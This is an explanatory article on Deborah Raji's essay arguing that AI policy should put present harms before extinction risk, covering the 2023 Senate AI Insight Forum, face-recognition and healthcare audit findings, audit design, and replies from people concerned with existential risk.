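# Deborah Raji's "AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future" and the dispute over extinction risk in AI policy

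## The essay and the Senate meeting behind it

"AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future" is an essay by the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji, which The Atlantic published in October 2023. The month before, Raji had attended a US Senate meeting with Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It was the first of the AI Insight Forums, nine closed meetings on artificial intelligence that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer convened that autumn. Raji argued that policymakers should use audits, accountability and remedies to address what AI systems do to people now, before they turn to speculative threats. Her essay is part of a longer dispute about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, and about how much time legislators should spend on it.

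Raji, a Nigerian-Canadian researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, studies algorithmic audits, which are structured tests of whether a system, as built and used, meets stated standards of performance, fairness or law. She came to the subject as an intern at the machine-learning company Clarifai in 2017, where, according to TIME's 2023 profile *Inioluwa Deborah Raji*, she helped train a model to screen out explicit images. The model kept flagging innocent pictures of people of colour. The pornographic images in its training data showed a more varied set of people than the stock photographs used as examples of safe content, so the model had in effect learned to treat darker skin as a sign of explicit content. The fault came from an ordinary choice of data rather than any advanced capability, and somebody found it by looking at the model's output.

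On her website, Raji describes the work that followed as a study of how engineering choices affect what a model does once people use it, who reads the measurements of its performance, and what this means for consumer protection, product liability, procurement and discrimination law. The work covers both large pre-trained models and older decision software.

### The extinction statement and Schumer's plan

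In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman signed it, and an article in Scientific American said that hundreds of industry leaders did. In their TIME essay *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan counted more than a hundred AI professors among the signatories.

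Altman's signature drew suspicion. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future*, an essay on the site Tech Policy Press, argued that an imagined catastrophe is useful to people with money in AI because it creates urgency and nobody can disprove it. Altman had recently suggested that European regulation might push his company out of Europe. That regulation dealt with present issues of privacy, copyright and police use of AI. The argument has some force as a comment on Altman's motives but much less against the professors who signed, and in any case a signatory's motive does not settle whether the risk is real.

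The Scientific American article made the other half of the complaint, that the real threat is the harm people already suffer: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software. Raji wrote neither piece, and both focus their criticism more narrowly on talk of human extinction than she does.

People often describe the quarrel as one between two communities. "AI ethics" usually refers to researchers and advocates who focus on present harms, meaning injuries that deployed AI systems already cause, and "AI safety" to those who focus on catastrophic or existential risk. *Can Humanity Survive AI*, Garrison Lovely's article for the magazine Jacobin, places Raji among the most prominent voices of AI ethics. But many people work on both kinds of problem, and the labels describe people's starting concerns better than their daily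 work. Chan works on AI safety, but he gives his particular interests as evaluation and regulation, which are close to Raji's. He and Brauner wrote their essay to argue that doomsday risks are no reason to stop talking about present harms.

In a June 2023 speech, Schumer launched a framework for AI policy and announced the forums. CSIS (2023), a Washington think tank, hosted and transcribed the speech. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), the fullest public record of the series, quotes his view that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" would not be enough. A month later, Axios' *Schumer, humbled by AI, crafts crash course for Senate* (2023) reported that he wanted senators to learn how complicated the technology was before they tried to regulate it, and that he accepted they were a long way from agreement on a bill. The Senate AI Working Group later recorded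 that three briefings, the last of them classified, were held over the summer before the forums began.

Schumer's list of forum topics had separate entries for the workforce, copyright, privacy, national security and "guarding against doomsday scenarios". The last entry is relevant to Raji's account of the first meeting because Schumer had already set aside another day to discuss extinction.

### Who sat at the table on 13 September

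Twenty-two guests came to the first forum. According to Miller, more than 65 senators were in the audience, about two-thirds of the chamber. Besides Musk, Gates and Altman, the guests included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of several unions also attended, as did Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights.

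The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* counted 13 technology chief executives among the 22 guests, though that figure seems to include Gates and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who no longer ran their companies. The same article counted only three researchers, ethicists and advocates: Raji, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, and Jack Clark, a founder of the AI company Anthropic. That count is odd because it includes Clark, who worked for a developer, and omits people such as Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics expert, and Janet Murguía of the civil rights group UnidosUS, who both appear in the guest list that the trade association CDIA compiled from news accounts. The guest list was still weighted toward industry. Miller estimates that around sixty percent of the guests were public figures from well-known technology companies.

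Raji had complained about this two weeks earlier. In a post on X on 31 August, which The Daily Beast reproduced, she wrote that civil society, academia and advocacy groups were badly underrepresented, and suspected that many people in government "falsely assume those groups are less familiar with the tech". Schumer's prepared speech, *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, gives her suspicion some support. He called the guests "a very balanced group" and welcomed sceptics from outside the industry, such as labour and civil rights groups, and "skeptics from inside the industry who have the necessary technical experience". Raji, a Berkeley computer scientist who tests AI systems and works for neither a union nor a company, does not fit comfortably into either group.

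The senators mostly listened. They could submit written questions but could not question the guests directly, and the press could not enter. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, an Associated Press report (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023), says each guest had three minutes to speak. That comes to a little over an hour of statements if everyone kept to time. "All of the senators are sitting there, and ask no questions," Senator Elizabeth Warren complained (Fortune, 2023). Schumer replied that senators needed to hear from experts in such a technical field, and he compared the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American semiconductor manufacturing.

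Unlike the CHIPS Act, which gave money to an industry, Raji's proposals would impose obligations on one. The firms that would have to meet those obligations held most of the seats at the Senate meeting.

### The argument of the essay

Raji's thesis is about the order in which legislators should take up issues. The steps below roughly paraphrase her position.

1. AI systems already in use injure people, and those people often have no one who must answer for the injury.
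2. Audits can find such failures, and rules on accountability can oblige someone to put them right.
3. Executives and others describe to legislators a future AI whose powers, for good or ill, they exaggerate.
4. Legislators who take these descriptions at face value will plan for an imagined technology and neglect the one in use.
5. Legislators should therefore deal with the technology in use first.

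The remedy has three parts that people tend to conflate. An audit finds out, for example, how often a system misidentifies a particular group of people. Accountability means that someone must answer for that failure. Redress gives the injured person something, such as a corrected decision or compensation. A law could easily supply one part without the others, for instance by requiring companies to test their products but letting them keep the results private.

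The claim that deployed systems injure people is the best supported of the five, and it rests on audit findings that are independent of the Senate meeting. Later events could most easily weaken the claim about exaggeration, because a promise that was overblown in September 2023 may come true some years later, and the speaker would then have been early rather than wrong. Even then, much of Raji's case would still hold. Someone the police arrest because of a bad face match needs a remedy whether or not AI ever cures cancer, and a more capable system in wider use arguably gives auditors more to do.

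The claim about neglect doesn't fully support the conclusion. If imagined futures distract legislators, they should pay more attention to the present, but putting the present first requires a further premise. It could be that present harms are worse, that they are certain while the others are doubtful, or that a legislature can do something useful today only about present harms. People who worry about extinction reject the first premise outright and have answers to the other two. The third seems the natural reading for an auditor, since legislators can write rules about harms that someone can measure, while a standard for a hypothetical system is hard to draft and harder to enforce. The headline's "matters more" suggests the stronger claim that present harms are worse, which an argument about what legislators can usefully do now does not need.

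Philosophers have since named a similar argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls it the Distraction Argument. It holds that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as leading political leaders to aim their proposals at future developments, and that if it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms of today. This is a causal claim, and evidence about legislators' behaviour can count for or against it. Raji also argues that present harms are neglected, but she blames a wider class of talk, including executives' promises. Showing that extinction warnings don't draw attention away from present harms would refute the Distraction Argument but leave much of hers intact, since executives' promises might still do so.

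### What Raji told MIT Technology Review

Raji's interview with MIT Technology Review in September 2023, before the essay appeared, is evidence that her target is wider. She said that talk of extreme risks had been less prominent at the forum than she had expected. By her account, promises of cures and abundance dominated, and the room grew most tense when the subject was audits and evaluation by outsiders.

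Raji objected to exaggeration of what AI can do, whether hopeful or fearful. Talk of extinction is one form of it, but by her own account the people warning of extinction did not dominate the meeting. A senator who believes that AI is about to end either disease or the human species is thinking about a machine far more powerful than the one that screens a job application, and is not asking whether the screening works.

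She also described an exchange with Musk about driverless cars. The subject suits her argument better than most because it involves both AI's present and its imagined future. Musk's company Tesla was among those that had promised fully self-driving cars for years. Meanwhile, its partially automated cars were already on public roads, where they could hurt people without any further advance in AI.

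Her most interesting remark is about the tension over audits. A third-party audit is done by people whom the developer neither employs nor controls, so the developer can't choose the test or hide the result. Audits would constrain the companies at the meeting immediately, while a warning about the distant future wouldn't constrain them until somebody turned it into law. If the executives did relax during the grand forecasts and tense up when outside testers were mentioned, that fits her view of whose interests the forecasts serve. But the tension could also have arisen simply because audits were the most concrete proposal on offer, and people argue about concrete proposals.

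### What other people reported

Schumer's account is a useful check on Raji's, since he ran the meeting and wanted it to look like a success. In remarks his office published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum*, he recalled that Gates had talked about feeding the hungry and another guest about curing cancer. One person had asked for $32 billion for what Schumer called transformational innovation. He mentioned "doomsday scenarios" twice, each time after the word "even" at the end of a list that began with bias and jobs. The balance of topics in his remarks is close to what Raji described.

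In his prepared opening, Schumer spoke of AI that would unlock new cures and protect the global food supply, so not all the optimism came from the executives. The text does not mention extinction. In it, he called for AI systems to be more accountable and transparent but did not specify who would check.

Press accounts give extinction a larger part. Kang's New York Times report, *In Show of Force, Silicon Valley Titans Pledge ‘Getting This Right’*, opened with Musk's warning of civilisational risks, followed by Pichai on health and energy and Zuckerberg on open systems. Jalonick and O'Brien report that Musk and Schmidt both raised existential risks. Harris, another guest, told Fox Business on the sidelines that AI could threaten humanity's existence if it stayed on its present path. These accounts are consistent with Raji's, since she said only that such talk was less prominent than she had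 expected. Reporters also tend to favour a dramatic warning from a famous speaker over more ordinary topics, so the order of topics in a news story is poor evidence of how much time the meeting spent on each.

Miller's list of the topics discussed supports Raji's account. It covers elections and deepfakes, high-risk applications, the workforce, national security and privacy, but not extinction. The agenda may explain that omission just as well as indifference among the guests, because Schumer had promised a separate forum on doomsday scenarios, which he held in December.

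Accounts of the meeting differ on audits. An attendee who spoke anonymously to Jalonick and O'Brien saw broad support in the room for independent assessments of AI systems, while Raji saw tension. Miller places the main disagreement elsewhere, in whether Congress should create a new agency for AI or rely on existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards. These accounts could all be true. Every guest raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government had a role in regulating AI, but such general agreement commits them to little. Companies can favour independent assessment in principle and still object to the particulars, such as who appoints the assessor, what the assessor may see and whether the public may read the findings. This is a guess, though, and the anonymous attendee may simply have judged the mood differently from Raji.

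Two more guests, Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a longer account in the podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), where they recalled criticising Meta's language model in front of Zuckerberg. Both were from the worried end of the debate, and one was telling reporters about threats to humanity that same week, but the moment they singled out was a confrontation with a company about a product it had already built. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers made a similar demand after the meeting. In the headline of its press release, her union told Congress not to leave oversight to the companies that had created the technology.

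These accounts can show that somebody said something. Schumer and Raji wanted different things from the day, so when both remember promises of cures, there is little reason to doubt that guests made them. The accounts are much less reliable about proportions. The forum left no public transcript, so nobody outside the room can tell how many minutes went to extinction or hunger, or how serious the tension over audits was. The accounts even differ on the meeting's length. Kang describes a three-hour session, while Miller's tracker implies that Schumer had allotted six hours, perhaps because the reporters counted only the morning. Raji's most quoted observation, "less than I expected", is also hard to interpret because it depends on what she expected, and she had gone in wary.

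Outsiders can study a public hearing more closely than a closed forum. The day before the forum, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee took evidence on AI in open session, and Tech Policy Press published the full transcript. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) was able to analyse the themes of that subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 hearings, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and worked to shape how legislators understood AI's past, present and future. Making the forum public would have let outsiders check Raji's account line by line, but Leach's findings suggest that it would not by itself have changed who spoke.

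## What audits of deployed systems have found

The auditors whose findings support Raji's position published their methods and numbers, so others can check them. One of Raji's first published audits retested commercial face-analysis software that her co-author, Joy Buolamwini, had examined the year before.

### Gender Shades and the retest

In 2017 several companies sold software that classified faces in photographs as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three of these products, from Microsoft, IBM, and the Chinese company Megvii, which made Face++. In two of the photograph collections that researchers normally used for such tests, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a product could do badly on darker faces and still get a good overall score.

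Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the countries cover a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale, which the auditors split into lighter and darker halves. They sent every portrait to every product as a paying software developer would, so they did not need any company's code or training data. They counted errors separately for darker women, darker men, lighter women and lighter men.

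Microsoft's product had an overall error rate of 6.3%, but it made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men and misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women. IBM's product and Megvii's Face++ misclassified about one in three darker-skinned women. Skin colour alone does not explain the gap, since Face++ did marginally better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. Poor photographs don't explain it either. Some of the African portraits were of lower quality, so the auditors looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were comparable to the European ones and included many people of both skin types, and they found the gap there too.

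In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) asked whether publishing such results changes anything. The companies had received the findings in December 2017, about seven weeks before the public learned which firms were involved. Computer security researchers similarly give firms time to fix a flaw before announcing it. All three companies released new versions within seven months. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini tested the new versions on the portraits. They also tested products from two companies that the first audit had left out, Amazon, which was marketing face recognition to police, and Kairos, a small firm. The table shows the share of faces in each group that each product mislabelled.

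| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter men, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 0.0% | not tested | 8.7% |
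| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 0.0% | not tested | 6.6% |

Amazon and Kairos make a poor control group. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have improved just as quickly from a worse start, and Raji and Buolamwini did not pick them at random. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, which is better evidence that it mattered. Even so, in August 2018, six months after the first press reports of the problem, Amazon was selling a product that failed on darker-skinned women almost as often as IBM's had in 2017.

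IBM also ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM counted only answers that its software gave a confidence score above 99%. Both numbers can be correct, but a customer who uses every answer will get an error rate closer to 17%.

The audit tested only how well software guesses sex from a portrait. Police software matches a face to a name, and a fix for the first task may not fix the second. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms in 2019, it found 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Efforts to fix the systems also raised a problem of consent. To widen its training data, IBM assembled a set of faces from pictures on the photo site Flickr, whose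 users had no chance to consent to that use.

### From an error rate to an injury

A software error such as a mislabelled portrait of a Senegalese politician does harm only when an institution acts on it. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, over watches stolen from a shop, because face-recognition software had matched an old driving-licence photograph of him to a poor still from the shop's camera. He had nothing to do with the theft and spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2024 the city settled his lawsuit and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a face match alone.

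In this case, the software produced a false match, and the police then treated it as an identification. An audit of the software alone would have caught only the false match, whereas the settlement deals with the police's error. One arrest can't show how often this happens.

The best-known medical case concerns a tool from the health company Optum, which hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), compared the tool's scores with patients' health. The tool predicted how much each patient would cost in future. Hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, so Black patients tended to get lower scores than equally sick white patients and were less likely to get extra care. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share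 of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. They needed medical records as well as scores to find this, so an outsider could not have done it by posing as a customer.

In *The urgent need for accountability in predictive AI*, a statement to Schumer and three other senators, Narayanan (2023) used the case to show how no one ends up taking responsibility. The hospitals blamed Optum, and Optum replied that its tool predicted costs accurately, as designed, which left the hospitals responsible for how they had used it.

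Narayanan's other medical example, a clearer failure, is a tool the software company Epic sold to predict which hospital patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported its accuracy as 76–83%, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers measured 63%. Accuracy here means the chance that the tool gives a higher risk score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so random guessing would get 50%.

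### The argument that many products simply do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) think policymakers overlook cases like Epic's tool. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, they argue that people debating AI usually assume a product does what its seller claims, and go straight to asking whether it is fair, explainable or open to misuse. A regulator can weigh a working product's benefits against its harms, but a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh and should not be on the market.

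"The Fallacy of AI Functionality," a 2022 paper Raji co-wrote, draws on a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies. It takes the 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself failed and sorts them by cause. Some products attempt something impossible, such as reading criminal tendencies from a face. Others are badly engineered. The team behind Idaho's formula for disability assistance threw out two-thirds of its records because of errors, then built the formula on the rest. A product can also fail only once it is in use. Las Vegas police ran almost half of one year's face searches on unsuitable photographs.

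The last cause is what sellers tell their customers. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face-recognition software on photos of members of Congress at the default setting, and it wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon answered that police should use a much stricter setting. But its own promotional material had suggested settings like the one in the test, and at least one police customer did not know to change the default.

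Raji and her co-authors also criticize other critics of AI. They use the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the industry's boasts in order to raise alarm about them. They find fault with fairness research too. Auditors of hiring tools often check whether a tool selects people from protected groups at no less than four-fifths of the rate for others, a test that choosing applicants at random would pass, and rarely check whether the people selected are good at the job.

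The argument is useful in law because discrimination cases raise hard questions, while the law already has familiar remedies for a product that fails to do what its seller promised. The Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims, and buyers can sue for breach of warranty. Injured people can in principle sue over a defective product, although as of 2022 defective software had never led to a product-liability verdict.

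The paper's opening claim that deployed AI systems "often do not work" is stronger than its evidence. A collection of failures can show how many ways there are to fail, but not how many systems succeed. The word "work" is also ambiguous, as the authors admit. They count the care-allocation tool among their failures. It did predict costs, but it failed to find the sickest patients, which is what the hospitals wanted it for. Deciding that a product doesn't work therefore often involves deciding whose purpose counts, which brings back some of the argument that the focus on functionality was supposed to avoid.

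### What an outside auditor needs

If sellers' claims are unreliable, someone else has to test the products. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn against treating the word "audit" as a "magic incantation". They studied thirteen audit schemes in other fields, from organic food to nursing homes, to learn what makes an audit worth having.

Raji and her co-authors regard lack of access as the most serious weakness of AI auditing. Every scheme they examined gave auditors some way to see confidential information, whereas people who test AI products from outside often have to scrape data and risk a lawsuit. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertisements, and the face-recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had scrutinised it. Raji and her co-authors want professional standards that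 limit auditors' legal liability and penalise auditors who misuse what they see. They argue that trade secrecy is no good reason to refuse access, because a company can let an auditor test a model without handing it over.

An auditor's independence depends mostly on who picks and pays the auditor. In a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the audited firm did. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one. An auditor hired by the company may still, by convention, be called a "third party". Raji and her co-authors say that such an audit may be no different from an internal one if the company also sets the scope and little happens after the audit.

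The hiring-software company HireVue commissioned an AI audit and then required anyone who wanted to read the report to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, give this as a reason to standardise audit methods and disclosure. They surveyed 152 people in and around AI auditing. Only 56 had taken part in an audit of an AI system, and 11 described themselves as third-party auditors. The sample may not be representative, but it suggests that few outsiders were doing this work.

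Standards matter because inspectors disagree. In one study, food-safety inspectors looking at the same conditions differed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. *Outsider Oversight* recommends that auditors ask narrow questions they can settle by reference to the law, such as whether an advertising platform breaks the Fair Housing Act, rather than vague ones such as whether there is bias. But if the rules are very detailed, auditors may tick the boxes and stop thinking.

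Finally, a bad audit result has to lead to action. The proposals include a register of all audit reports, at least in summary, and repeat audits after release. Outsiders learned through repeat audits that Facebook was still showing job and housing advertisements in a discriminatory way after it had promised to stop. *Who Audits the Auditors?* adds that people should know when an algorithm is making decisions about them, because someone who doesn't know that software refused her application cannot complain about the software.

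### The objection from AI Now

Some of the sharpest critics of audits share most of Raji's concerns. Sarah Myers West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, where Raji held a fellowship in 2019–2020. West was disappointed that Schumer's effort seemed to emphasize audits. Audits leave inevitably underfunded outsiders to police companies worth many billions, which she called "a fairly weak foundation". She pointed instead to rules that stop a use outright, such as local bans on face recognition.

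The AI Now Institute has made the case at greater length. Audits regulate procedure, so a large company can treat them as a business expense and carry on. Firms such as Microsoft and Google have published their own audit tools and so help define what an audit is. An audit also tests whether a system works properly, which can draw attention away from whether anyone should use it even if it works. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) gives similar grounds for concern about the commercial side of auditing, where traditional audit firms, standards bodies and venture capital are shaping the new profession.

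Raji's design addresses the point about money fairly well. A central fund would pay auditors, an oversight board would discipline them, and a national incident-reporting system would direct limited effort to the products that attract the most complaints. A legal right of access would also make each audit cheaper, since outsiders now spend much of their effort getting the data. But the fund would still need money, and the board would need staff. Raji and her co-authors concede that the job far exceeds what government agencies can currently do, which is partly why they want journalists, law firms and public-interest groups to qualify as auditors as well as academics.

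The design is less useful for judging whether a system should exist. A face-recognition product with equal error rates for everybody could still be highly effective for tracking protesters, and an accuracy test would not detect that problem. Audits and bans seem to work better together than West's contrast suggests. Campaigners and lawmakers cited *Gender Shades* when they pressed for limits on police use of face recognition, and in June 2020, amid protests over racial justice, IBM left the market while Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police. AI Now itself calls third-party audits "pivotal in galvanizing advocacy". Its objection applies most strongly to audits that companies commission for themselves, which Raji also distrusts.

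### How the claim stands in 2026

Most of this evidence is several years old. The face-analysis figures are from 2017 and 2018, and the collection of 283 failures ends in 2021, before ChatGPT's public release.

The strongest models have become far more capable since then, and "often do not work" is too blunt a description of them. None of the audits above tested a current general-purpose model, so they are a poor guide to how often today's products fail.

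Even a capable product can do harm if people misjudge what it can do. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists this among the risks of general-purpose AI, because people who expect too much of a system may rely on it too heavily and suffer when it falls short. It adds that misleading advertising could become a substantial source of this risk. Raji makes a similar complaint about how Amazon sold face recognition to police.

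A better version of the claim for 2026 is that doing well on one task is poor evidence of reliability on another, and that someone has to test the product people use.

The original claim probably holds up best for the older software that scores defendants, borrowers and job applicants. According to Narayanan, most of it uses simple statistics that have little in common with chatbots, and its accuracy is limited because the future depends on things nobody knows yet. Even a more powerful model can't be used to predict from a loan application that the borrower will fall ill next spring. His figures are from 2023 or earlier, though, and newer audits could lead to a different conclusion.

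*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* also used AI's poor performance to dismiss the fear that humans will lose control of a highly intelligent AI. It called this fear "extremely premature", because AI has to work before it can be dangerous by working too well. This argument has held up worse than the rest of the paper. The premise that AI performs poorly gets weaker as systems succeed at more tasks, and audits of face-analysis software from 2018 cannot support it.

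Audits are the wrong way to assess extinction risk from future AI. An audit tests one version of a product under chosen conditions, and the result can quickly become outdated. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women, for example, fell from 20.8% to 1.5% in fifteen months. The International Scientific Report also warns that some failures appear only in realistic use, so even an informative test of a model may not support firm conclusions about the product. An auditor can check whether today's model has some dangerous ability, but a reassuring result covers only that model and those tests, not a more capable future model.

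## How people worried about extinction risk have replied

Audits of today's products can't show legislators whether a future model might kill everyone, so people who worry about extinction have to rely on argument. Most of them have replied to cruder arguments than Raji's. An article in Scientific American called AI's potential to wipe out humanity "imagined", and other critics regard the idea as corporate publicity. Raji's claim is about what legislators should deal with first, so showing that the fear of extinction is sincere, or even reasonable, is not enough to refute it.

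The journalist Garrison Lovely came closest to answering Raji directly. He interviewed her for *Can Humanity Survive AI*, which Jacobin published in January 2024, three months after her Atlantic essay. He responds to what she told him and does not mention the essay. Lovely recalled in *My Cover Story in Jacobin* that he spent five months on the article and spoke with three dozen people. He discloses a tie to one side of the dispute, a past grant from a fund that gets money from Open Philanthropy, then the main funder of AI safety organisations. The other people quoted below were answering the general view that talk of extinction is a distraction or a sham.

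### What Raji told Lovely

Raji suggested that if the technology giants know they have to be the villain in some way, they would prefer the danger to be "abstract and long-term in timeline". In *Can Humanity Survive AI*, Lovely calls this far more plausible than the idea that large companies want people to believe their products might kill everyone.

Her version can be true even if nobody is lying. A company that sells face recognition to police only has to be more comfortable discussing the distant future than last month's arrests. Some of Lovely's own reporting supports her. In November 2023 Altman told an audience that "current models are fine" and that heavy regulation was probably unnecessary for the next couple of generations. Markus Anderljung, policy chief at the AI safety think tank GovAI, wanted some rules for today's most capable models but thought it would be "a lot more politically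 viable" to regulate systems not yet built. That is a sensible tactical judgement, but it is also roughly how present harms come to be dealt with last.

Raji also told Lovely that much of the animosity between the two communities comes from one side having "way more money and power" and being able to push its agenda more directly. Lovely cites an estimate that AI safety start-ups and nonprofits received $144 million in 2022, four times the 2020 figure, but he found no equivalent number for AI ethics. He then points out that corporate investment in AI was far larger than either community's funding, at more than $600 billion from 2020 to 2022. This is true, but Raji's complaint was about the two communities' relative influence, which the comparison with industry doesn't address.

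Some prominent people on the safety side had given the ethics side reason to feel dismissed. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in 2022 that some people working on long-term AI policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider" immediate harms. When CNN asked the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton why he had not backed Timnit Gebru after Google forced her out, he replied that her concerns were not "as existentially serious" as his own.

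### Two concerns and one committee

Many of the people Lovely interviewed argued that AI can cause harm now and also end the world later. They often compare this to climate change, where few people would say that the effort to limit long-term warming dangerously distracts from oil spills and air pollution. Some researchers work on both kinds of problem. Sam Bowman, for example, signed the extinction statement and has also done research on reducing algorithmic bias.

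This is a good answer to anyone who thinks extinction is unlikely because bias is real. It is a weaker answer to Raji, because two real problems can still compete for the same committee's time.

The climate comparison also works better for some policies than for others. Burning less coal cuts both soot and carbon dioxide, so one law can serve both goals. A cap on the size of future training runs would not have helped Robert Williams when he was jailed in Detroit. But some AI measures resemble the coal case. Gebru and GovAI both want stronger protection for whistleblowers, and Buolamwini supports a campaign against autonomous weapons whose aims many safety advocates would share. Raji wants outsiders to have a legal right to test models, which would help people looking for dangerous abilities as much as people looking for bias. The compatibility reply is strongest for measures like these, because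 the order of priorities hardly matters.

Another difference, which Lovely concedes, is that climate scientists agree about warming, while the idea that humans could permanently lose control to machines "remains far from a scientific consensus".

### Whose interests the fear serves

Sarah Myers West of AI Now told Lovely that she saw the existential-risk narrative as a tactic to "take all the air out of the room" and prevent meaningful action in the present. Ajeya Cotra, who researched AI risk at Open Philanthropy, found this exasperating. She called concern about extinction "a very anti-industry belief to have", because if companies are building something that will kill everyone, the law should restrict them very strictly.

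Lovely backs her up by looking at who signed the extinction statement. Most of the nearly 700 signatories were academics, and only one, Dustin Moskovitz of the software firm Asana, ran a publicly traded company. His fortune also finances Open Philanthropy. Nobody from Amazon, Apple or IBM signed, and no Meta executive did. These numbers don't fit well with Scientific American's phrase "hundreds of industry leaders." But counting only publicly traded companies understates the industry's part, because the heads of the leading AI labs also signed. Those labs included DeepMind, which Google owned, and OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested $13 billion.

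David Krueger (2026), a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, gave a historical version of the same defence on 2 February to a Canadian House of Commons committee studying AI regulation. In his testimony, available on openparliament.ca, he said it was "demonstrably false" that fear of extinction is a corporate publicity stunt, because the concern is decades old. Krueger was already worried when he came to the field after taking an online course in 2012, and he hoped that experts had good reasons not to be. He found that almost nobody was thinking about it. He said that the subject was taboo for most of his career, and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it.

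OpenAI and Anthropic cannot have invented the fear, since neither company existed in 2012. That does not settle how companies use it now, and Krueger himself allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products, which is close to Raji's complaint after the Senate forum. His own proposals plainly conflict with the industry's plans. He wants governments to cut off the supply of chips that the race depends on, and in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* he praised Canadian lawmakers for seeking an international prohibition on superintelligence.

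So Cotra is right about where the belief leads if legislators act on it. Raji's remark is about the period before they act, when a company loses nothing by issuing a warning. The two positions imply different behaviour from companies once somebody drafts a binding rule, and Lovely's evidence on this point favours Raji. He cites an investigation that found that Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, was influential in a failed attempt to keep models like those behind ChatGPT out of the EU's AI Act.

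### How small a probability is enough

The philosopher David Chalmers gave Lovely an argument that does address priorities. He said that people have reason to worry about human-level AI even if they aren't certain it is coming: "If it's 5 percent, that's something we have to worry about."

His 5 percent is the chance of human-level AI, which is not the same as the chance of extinction. Leaving aside other routes to disaster, the chance of extinction is

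P(extinction) = P(human-level AI) × P(extinction, given human-level AI).

If we assume for illustration that the second factor is 10 percent, the product is 0.5 percent, which amounts to 40 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive. Lovely adds that anyone who values future generations should regard extinction as categorically worse than a catastrophe people survive. He also cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine-learning researchers put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or more.

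This is a serious objection if Raji puts present harms first because they are certain and extinction is doubtful. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect. Even a law that made only a small difference, lowering the risk from 0.5 percent to 0.495 percent, would save 400,000 lives in expectation.

A better answer from her side is that nobody knows whether, or by how much, a particular rule for hypothetical systems would lower the risk, whereas an auditor can measure whether a face-recognition error rate has fallen. The survey figures are opinions that aren't based on any record of past cases. Melanie Mitchell, who studies complex systems, and Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Lovely that they saw no evidence for the extinction case.

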